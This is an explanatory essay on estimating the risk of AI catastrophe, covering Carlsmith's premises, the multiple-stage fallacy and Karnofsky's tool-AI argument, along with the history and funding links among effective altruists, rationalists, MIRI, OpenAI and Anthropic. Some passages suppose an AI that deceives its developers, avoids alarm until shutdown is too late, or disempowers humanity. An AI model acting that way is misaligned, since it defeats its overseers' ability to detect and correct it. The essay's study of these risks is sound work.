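In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, put a number on each step. He considered AIs that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain by controlling people. He then estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070:

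| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
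| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He never claimed the first figure was precise. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and what he had been thinking about, and using low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. He also worried that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about AI.

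Carlsmith could have more than doubled his estimate by changing several of his premises only slightly. Raising just one of the first five figures by ten percentage points increases the product to 6.4% at most, but raising all five by ten points increases it to 12%. Lowering all five by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. Raising all five by twenty points, with each capped at 95%, gives 23%.

Some of the premises also look more likely than they did in 2021, now that companies are spending billions of dollars on AI agents. If you are certain that people can build these AIs and will want to, Carlsmith's other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%.

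Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made his own estimate before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He writes in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated one premise. This is some evidence that Carlsmith's figures didn't just reflect his mood. But Shah used the same six premises, so if they leave out an important route to catastrophe, both estimates are too low.

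### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six 50% chances together gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

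By the following spring Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's logic he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number that is much too small. He describes three mistakes behind it:

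- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
- They overlook other ways to reach the same outcome, so they multiply by stages that aren't necessary.
- They avoid very high probabilities, which sound overconfident, so they can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

You can see how much the failure to update matters with some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who has a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then

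0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%,

the same as Silver's. But his chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%,

about seven times as high as Silver's product. Every victory makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate. After four of them, his chance of passing the last two is about 72%, close to what the markets said.

*Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges that Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's clearer mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% after imagining that Trump had won the earlier ones.

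Better multiplication might not have been enough, though. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver later described his early figures as only "subjective odds" and said he had too little historical data for a formal model. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, argues in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the polls had pointed clearly to Trump for a long time and that Silver should have followed them. Researchers who forecast AI takeovers can't do the same, because they have no polls.

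### Is it really a fallacy?

Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by considering about thirty things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier problems not happening, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. He thinks the method helps people avoid the planning fallacy because it makes them consider each step.

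One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out how hard it is to do this properly. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that someone would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival. Kaufman would have had to adjust dozens of numbers for possibilities like this. But a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

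The multiplication rule is a theorem, so multiplying the conditional probabilities of an argument's steps gives the correct probability that every step holds, as long as those conditional probabilities are correct. Yudkowsky has found some common ways to get them wrong, but his name for them, the "multiple-stage fallacy", makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake.

Carlsmith knew about this objection and tried a version with only three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 4.6%. This is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent. But he is right that using fewer premises has its own danger, because if you ask directly whether AI will disempower humanity, you may forget how many things would have to happen first.

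### How Bentham's Bulldog got 2.6%

The same argument broke out over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five things that could save us from a misaligned superintelligence:

- We never build one (10%).
- Ordinary training makes it safe enough (70%).
- If that fails, better alignment methods work (70%).
- If those fail too, the AI does something alarming and we shut it down in time (60%).
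- If we don't, it still can't defeat us (20%).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he multiplied the chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

He didn't find this reassuring. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, yet he thinks you are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. He wants many more people to work on alignment.

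Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the Bulldog had committed the multiple-stage fallacy in all three ways. Harms's best example is that the Bulldog counts alignment twice. The Bulldog expects better methods to work partly because the AI's drives can be trained with rewards, but by that stage he has already assumed that this kind of training failed. Together, the two stages imply a 91% chance that alignment succeeds. If he had given all alignment methods together a 70% chance, his final answer would have been 8.6%.

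The Bulldog says he did make each stage conditional on the failure of the others. He thinks his case differs from Silver's because a candidate who wins the early stages will very probably win the rest. But his own stages are linked too. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought. And if they failed because the AI was good at deceiving its developers, it may also be good at avoiding alarm until it's too late.

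Harms also objects to the 60% chance of a timely shutdown. The AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%. But this is the kind of calculation Harms has just criticised. A world that had united and defeated a dangerous AI would probably be very keen on a ban, so the last step might deserve much more than 80%.

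He suggests using only two stages instead: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might be fine. This avoids double counting but hides most of what he and the Bulldog disagree about.

### Five locks or five doors?

Suppose a burglar has a 50% chance of picking any lock. If your house has one door with five locks, he has to pick them all, and his chance of getting in is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If your house has five doors with one lock each, he needs to pick only one, and his chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But if all the locks are the same model, which he either knows how to open or doesn't, his chance is 50% at both houses.

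The Bulldog treats AI catastrophe as a conjunction, a claim that is true only if several other claims are all true. Harms sees survival as the conjunction, because we would have to avoid every one of several routes to catastrophe. Criminals could misuse an obedient AI, a single rogue AI could hold humanity hostage even if most others were safe, or people could gradually lose power to AIs that outcompete them.

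Carlsmith accepts that his premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. He describes estimates based on them as lower bounds, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because someone might, for example, build such a system out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He also leaves out cases in which people use AI to seize power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make the risk look smaller by moving part of it into another category. The Bulldog's 2.6% has the same problem, since he separately gives about 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

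Some researchers add up the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula with two paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment after an AI takeover, one where the AI is misaligned and one where it is aligned but we can't correct it. If every probability in the formula is 50%, misalignment contributes 12.5% and the other path 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an estimate of the risk from one kind of catastrophe covers the total risk only if you assume that every other route, such as gradual disempowerment, has zero probability.

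Listing many routes to a disaster can mislead people, just as listing many steps that must all happen can. Harms himself gives an example. If you assume a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, you get a 63% chance that it kills everyone by the end. But if we survived the first fifty years, we would probably have learned to control it, and the later years should be much safer. Some precautions also block several routes at once. If nobody builds superintelligence, it can't kill us by any route, and aligned AIs might help to stop rogue ones.

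Multiplying probabilities can still show what a confident person has to believe. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky, who declines to give a number, is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. To be that sure from Carlsmith's last four premises alone, you would have to be about 99.7% sure of each, on average. Someone less sure than that needs other routes to catastrophe to make up the difference, and has to show that those routes don't depend on the same doubtful premises. Arithmetic can't show how many routes there are or how closely they are linked, because that depends on how AIs behave and how people respond to them.

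## What does effective altruism share with the rationalists?

Effective altruists often multiply small probabilities by large stakes, and many of them learned to do it from rationalists. But their movement also has origins outside rationalism. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. You would wade in, even if it ruined your clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should also give up luxuries to save strangers abroad from hunger and disease.

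Two groups later made this more practical. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at a hedge fund, couldn't find out which charities did the most good with a donation, so in 2007 they founded GiveWell to investigate. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The two met because John Broome, an economist turned philosopher who helped supervise both their doctorates, told MacAskill to contact Ord.

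MacAskill counts LessWrong as effective altruism's third source, but the three groups had different priorities. Ord used to argue with LessWrong users about whether to focus on global health, and told them his group was at least doing something. MacAskill sat through five-hour seminars on superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and decided building a movement of donors was a better use of his time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that came out of those seminars, sold about 200,000 copies, where MacAskill would have guessed one or two thousand.

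### Which habits came from the Sequences?

Ozy Brennan traces several of effective altruists' habits to the rationalists. Effective altruists put numbers on their uncertainty, compare options by expected value, and admire "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They also worry about bias, so many of their organisations give job applicants a three-hour task. The task is graded by someone who doesn't know who did it, because interviewers tend to favour their friends and people who are good-looking or similar to themselves.

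Brennan doesn't think the Sequences delivered everything their readers hoped for, since reading them didn't make anyone noticeably more successful.

Some effective altruists learned many of the ideas they share with the rationalists from other sources. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, had met Bayes' theorem, expected utility, the research on biases, population ethics and even the arguments for many-worlds in university courses and other reading before he came across either community. Several others reported similar experiences. One of them, a philosopher, had taken a whole undergraduate course in decision theory, and pointed out that Broome had written well-known work on expected utility. Another said that AI risk, by contrast, had been new to him, and that it took him a long time to be convinced.

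Effective altruists could have learned most of the theory they share with rationalists in a good philosophy department. They could also have learned to follow an argument to an odd conclusion from Peter Singer's drowning-child argument. Without the rationalists, they would have been less likely to pick up forecasting, the preoccupation with bias, or the belief that AI might kill everyone.

### From future people to AI

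In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom explained why someone who wants to do as much good as possible might worry mainly about extinction. The paper starts with what looks like an argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. Every second of delay in settling these stars therefore means that more than ten trillion potential lives are never lived.

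But Bostrom concludes that safety is far more important than speed. Suppose a civilisation among the stars would last for a billion years. If we delay it by ten million years, we lose 1% of that time. If we reduce the chance of going extinct first by one percentage point, we gain, on average,

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years.

Someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should be willing to wait up to ten million years to make humanity one percentage point more likely to survive.

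It takes a few more steps to get from here to a donation to AI safety:

1. A future person's life counts as much as a present person's.
2. If humanity survives, there could be a vast number of future people.
3. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, so even a slight reduction in its probability is extremely valuable.
4. AI is the most likely cause of extinction.
5. Few people work on the problem, so one more person or donation can make a difference.

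Some philosophers dispute the first step because they think that failing to bring people into existence harms nobody. The first three steps would apply equally to asteroids. The fourth depends on the arguments in the Sequences, and effective altruists have tried to put numbers on it. In 2020 Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. These are Ord's judgements, and nobody can check the AI estimate against past cases.

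You can reach a similar conclusion without counting future people. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 70 million of the seven billion people then alive.

### Pascal's mugging

The standard objection to this kind of reasoning comes from Yudkowsky himself, who called it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. You are almost certain he is lying, but suppose you give his story a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Paying him then saves 1,000 lives on average for five dollars, which no charity can match. If you give his story a lower probability, he can threaten more people.

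Solomonoff induction makes the problem worse. It gives longer hypotheses lower probability, but you can write an unimaginably large number in a few symbols. The mugger can therefore increase the number of people he threatens much faster than the added length reduces the probability of his story.

Robin Hanson suggested that if a huge number of people exist, very few of them can decide what happens to all the others, so the chance that you are one of those few should shrink as the number grows. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also weaken Bostrom's. If 10²³ people might come after us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be among the few who decide whether they ever live.

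Most people refuse to pay the mugger. In the discussion of *Effective Altruism's Implicit Epistemology*, one participant doubts that common sense can justify refusing within the theory, because the mugger can always raise the stakes enough to outweigh a sceptical prior. He thinks people first judge that handing over the money would be ridiculous, then look for a reason.

Karnofsky gave a mathematical answer in 2011. Suppose that, before looking at any details, you expect a charity to do no good on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. Someone then estimates that it does X units of good, but the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also X. If both distributions are bell curves, Bayes' theorem gives an adjusted estimate of

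X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so you should expect less as the estimate gets larger.

This conclusion depends mostly on the bell curve, which makes results far from the average almost impossible. If a few charities are thousands of times better than a typical one, the starting distribution should allow for this, and large estimates will then shrink much less. The formula also assumes that the error grows as fast as the estimate, which seems right for a mugger's claim but not for a careful study.

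An argument can rely on a small probability without being a Pascal's mugging. Beckstead compared work on existential risk to voting in an American swing state, where one vote has about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Nobody thinks that people who vote for this reason have been tricked. The same chance of reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save, on average, seven people alive today.

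Karnofsky agreed he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, provided that he trusted the numbers. He objected to cases where he knew only that the probability seemed very low and couldn't think of a number small enough. It also bothered him that many arguments for working on existential risk would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposed projects and the people running them.

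His complaint applies more to particular donations than to AI risk in general. If you accept Carlsmith's 5%, you don't need astronomical stakes to be worried. But you still have to guess how much giving $1,000 to a particular research group would reduce that 5%, and you may have no more basis for that guess than for guessing whether the mugger is honest.

### Tallinn's bomb and Google Maps

In May 2011, Karnofsky talked by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who supported the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). They continued by email. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about whether AI safety research could be any use so early. Tallinn put the chance that an AI disaster would kill us in double digits, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb.

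Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky said designing safety tools at that point was a bit like designing Facebook before the internet.

Karnofsky suggested a different kind of AI in an email. Google Maps finds the best route and shows it to you, but it doesn't drive your car. He thought a very intelligent AI could do the same with any question, using only two lines of code, one to predict the results of an action and one to print the prediction.

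Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. In his example, the master program asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that his AI would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world, and he didn't think the institute's research would help much with that.

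### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

A year later Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained to LessWrong's readers why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute then aimed to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI with goals that suit humans, before anyone built a superintelligence. He made three main objections.

Karnofsky's first objection was that the plan would probably fail even if the institute carried it out well. Suppose it built a superintelligence, wrote a proof that its goals were Friendly, had a hundred brilliant people check the proof and then switched the machine on. Karnofsky gave this more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster. Cryptographers often prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that it used the wrong definition of security. They can learn from this and try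 again, but the institute would be making "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without any experiments.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software could run as a tool, that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and that people could use one to help design a safe agent later. He argued that the institute could be making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging programmers to build agents with carefully chosen goals.

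The third objection was that the scenario depended on too many assumptions. Specialised AIs might transform the world long before anyone built a general one, or making an AI intelligent might involve making it helpful. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. It had few impressive supporters, and its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also doubted that its staff were unusually rational. He enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of what he read, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which wouldn't show that the writer could play. He would have been more impressed by a successful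 company or a major prize.

The institute's supporters often told him that it deserved money even if it had only a tiny chance of success. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected the argument too. But he thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to save their money for better organisations.

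### What the institute said, and what happened to tool AI

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and admitted that Karnofsky's complaints were either right, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this admission strongly in the institute's favour.

In longer replies, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky argued that tool AI had dangers of its own. They said the institute wasn't committed to building an agent and that comparing tools with other approaches was part of its job. Karnofsky answered that if the institute's mission was so broad, donors would have fewer specific results to judge it by and so would need more evidence that its staff were exceptional. Muehlhauser also said that rationality is only a weak predictor of success, but Karnofsky thought it was a strong one among people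 who had started with the same advantages as most of the institute's supporters.

An AI tool could be dangerous without any intent to deceive. You can check a route on a map at a glance, but you can't check every effect of a plan to cure a disease, so the AI has to choose which ones to show you. If it leaves out one you would have cared about, the result could be as bad as if it had acted on its own.

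Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI could start out as a tool, since the first popular chatbots did little except answer questions. But a system that does your work is worth more than one that explains how to do it, so companies soon connected the chatbots to other software that let them act, much as Tallinn's master program would have done. Karnofsky also told Tallinn that programmers would probably need to understand and formalise general intelligence before they could build it. Instead, they trained large networks that they still don't understand well, which makes it harder to separate calculation from action as Karnofsky had proposed.

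### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss the work of the institute, by then renamed MIRI. According to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky thought civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's technical work would ever be useful to anyone, and whether it was attracting the right people.

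Steinhardt asked why MIRI couldn't rely more on statistical testing. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could make anyone even 90% sure that a superintelligence was safe. He said that even if a system works 10,000 times in a simulation, you don't know what it will do on its first try in the real world, where the conditions are different. Steinhardt answered that a system so easily disrupted by new conditions probably wouldn't work very well in the first place.

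Three years later, in September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about AI risk. He had assumed that if the danger were real, some group of experts would be studying it, or could at least explain why it wasn't worth worrying about. After many conversations with AI researchers, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had also come to think much more highly of the effective altruists and rationalists who had been worrying about AI for years, and regretted not taking their views more seriously.

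Karnofsky had only partly changed his mind, because he already thought in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at those risks. But he had used cluster thinking to discount an odd argument that experts ignored, and then found that the experts hadn't examined it. The episode supports Yudkowsky's view that a whole profession can neglect an important question, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's answer was right.

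By then Karnofsky could act on his new opinion. A GiveWell project to look for opportunities beyond proven charities had become Open Philanthropy, which gave away money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 Karnofsky made AI one of its priorities, because he thought there was at least a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of AI safety.

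### How many people belong to both?

Effective altruism and the rationalist community overlap but are distinct, although critics often treat them as one movement. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* calls them "virtually synonyms", which was an exaggeration even in 2014, when the overlap was greatest. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* analysed answers from 813 people who considered themselves effective altruists. Of these, 255 (31%) had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than twice as many as had heard of it from a friend. Researchers who later standardised the categories put the figure at 39%. Both figures may be too high, because the organisers advertised the survey on LessWrong.

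Ten years later the results were very different. About 1,850 people took part in the 2024 survey, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Fewer than 10% of them had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, and 8.4% through Scott Alexander's blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. The figure for Alexander's blog falls to 4.6% without people who found the survey there. Personal contacts introduced 17.9% to effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that effective altruists founded, introduced 15.8%.

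More people came across the rationalists after hearing of effective altruism. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents said *Astral Codex Ten* was important in getting them involved, and around a fifth said the same of LessWrong.

The newest results in LessWrong's *Surveys* are also from 2024. Only 279 people answered that survey, and they chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Of those who answered the question, 26% considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. But only 45% gave a plain yes when asked whether they were members of LessWrong, so rationalists may be reluctant to call themselves members of any group.

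LessWrong has had more influence on effective altruists who care about AI than on the movement as a whole. In one earlier survey, 26% of those who favoured work on AI or the long-term future had first heard of effective altruism through the forum, compared with 12% of all respondents.

### Where they differ

Rationalists want to reason well about everything, but not all of them want to spend their lives helping strangers. Effective altruists start from wanting to help, and many have little interest in quantum mechanics or cryonics. They also care about many causes besides AI. Jamie E and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that respondents in 2022 rated global poverty and AI risk highest, closely followed by preventing biological catastrophes.

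Some rationalists have hoped that better reasoning would turn people into effective altruists. *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?* breaks this hope into three claims: that rational people choose good causes by expected value, that they are better at helping, and that rationality makes them want to help more. The third is the hardest to believe, especially for anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis, since it implies that a brilliant mind could aim at making paperclips or getting rich. The post also considers whether the two movements grew together by accident, because they shared some early members.

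In 2024 effective altruists argued about whether to separate from the rationalists. Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lighthaven, had attracted bad publicity because some attendees held racist views. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding projects connected with the rationalist community. Moskovitz was vague about his reasons, but they seemed to include a longer history of problems.

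One EA Forum member worried that effective altruists would reject good reasoning along with the rationalists. For example, someone planning a conference might drop a talk on prediction markets just because it sounded too rationalist. He argued that if effective altruists no longer wanted to learn from people in Berkeley, they would have to put more effort into teaching these skills themselves. Others replied that nobody opposed clear thinking. They disliked the rationalist community or doubted that it was more rational than other people, and some thought it had made effective altruism less rational.

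Another member, from Sydney, suggested learning instead from the scientific sceptics, who investigate psychics and quack medicine. The first member looked for introductory material by sceptics and soon found a podcast by the New York City Skeptics, hosted by Julia Galef, who had co-founded CFAR.

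## How did rationalist ideas, people and money shape AI safety?

People worried about AI long before the rationalists did. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for anyone to interfere once it had started, so we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, he wrote, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

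The alignment problem and the idea of a fast takeoff had both been described in print before Yudkowsky was born. But neither man started an organisation or a research programme to deal with the danger, and for the next 35 years hardly anyone else did.

### An institute that wanted to build AI

Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He later described this as his worst mistake. Much of his case for catastrophe rests on the orthogonality thesis, which contradicts his earlier assumption.

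The institute was tiny, but from 2006 it ran the Singularity Summits, annual conferences where people who took superhuman AI seriously could meet each other and a few rich sympathisers. The most important sympathiser was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the institute's largest early donor.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to start the AI company DeepMind in London, both spoke at the 2010 summit. Legg's doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch. The two founders needed an investor who would take the idea of building a general AI seriously. According to the New York Times, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture capital firm became one of their first backers. In a LessWrong interview the next year, Legg named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century".

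Jaan Tallinn, a Skype programmer, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and asked to meet him. He later invested in DeepMind and helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014), which campaigns on AI and other dangers.

### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI and Anthropic

Nick Bostrom began writing about superintelligence in the late 1990s, when he and Yudkowsky belonged to the same mailing list for people who hoped technology would transform humanity. His *Superintelligence* (2014) cites Yudkowsky repeatedly and makes many of the same arguments.

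Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from building AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December.

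In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". This was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent twenty years trying to prevent what OpenAI was doing. Good evidence supports the claim about DeepMind. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check, because the emails and posts from 2015 show the influence of Bostrom's book and a fear of Google more clearly than any direct influence from Yudkowsky.

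Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led after he changed his mind about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its grant announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was an effective altruist, invested about $500 million. When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it and didn't identify with the term. By then she was married to Karnofsky, who had also joined Anthropic. Anthropic's early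 ties to effective altruism were much closer than her answer suggests, though people can outgrow a movement, and a company with thousands of business customers has reasons not to publicize its links to one.

People still move between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in six steps, joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019. His team investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. Somebody summed up those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

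### Who pays for AI safety?

The researcher Sebastian Farquhar estimated that worldwide spending on AI safety was about $6.6 million in 2016. By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) had spent about $336 million on the field, or roughly 12% of all its grants, according to a tally by Stephen McAleese on LessWrong. In early 2025, it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research.

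Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in December 2024 that more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, through Open Philanthropy. That figure excludes the large amount of safety research that AI companies fund themselves, and government money such as the £100 million Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy's share of total funding is considerably smaller, though nobody has a reliable total because companies don't publish what they spend.

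Even so, researchers outside the companies have depended heavily on money from one couple's foundation, Good Ventures. When it stopped funding projects connected with the rationalists in 2024, few other donors could make up the difference.

The number of people in the field has grown too. McAleese counted about 400 people working full-time on AI safety in 2022, three-quarters of them on technical research. In 2025 he counted about 1,100, of whom 600 were technical researchers. The total grew by about 40% a year, but the true rate may be lower, since he probably found some organisations in 2025 that he had missed before. Both counts also depend on the definition of AI safety, which usually excludes work such as stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

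### From perfect agents to trained models

For most of its history MIRI did mathematics. Its researchers studied idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and they compared this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could do this, but programmers knew what they were trying to approximate. MIRI thought nobody could describe a safe superintelligence even assuming unlimited computing power, and that people should be able to do so before building one.

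One problem they worked on concerns an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI will switch the successor on only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor will take an action only after proving that the action is safe.

1. The first AI can't check each of the successor's future proofs, because the successor is smarter. It needs a general guarantee that anything the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
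2. If both use the same axioms, the first AI has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety.
3. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. A consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove.

An AI can trust a successor with weaker axioms than its own, but that successor could trust only one with even weaker axioms, and so on. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found only partial ways around it.

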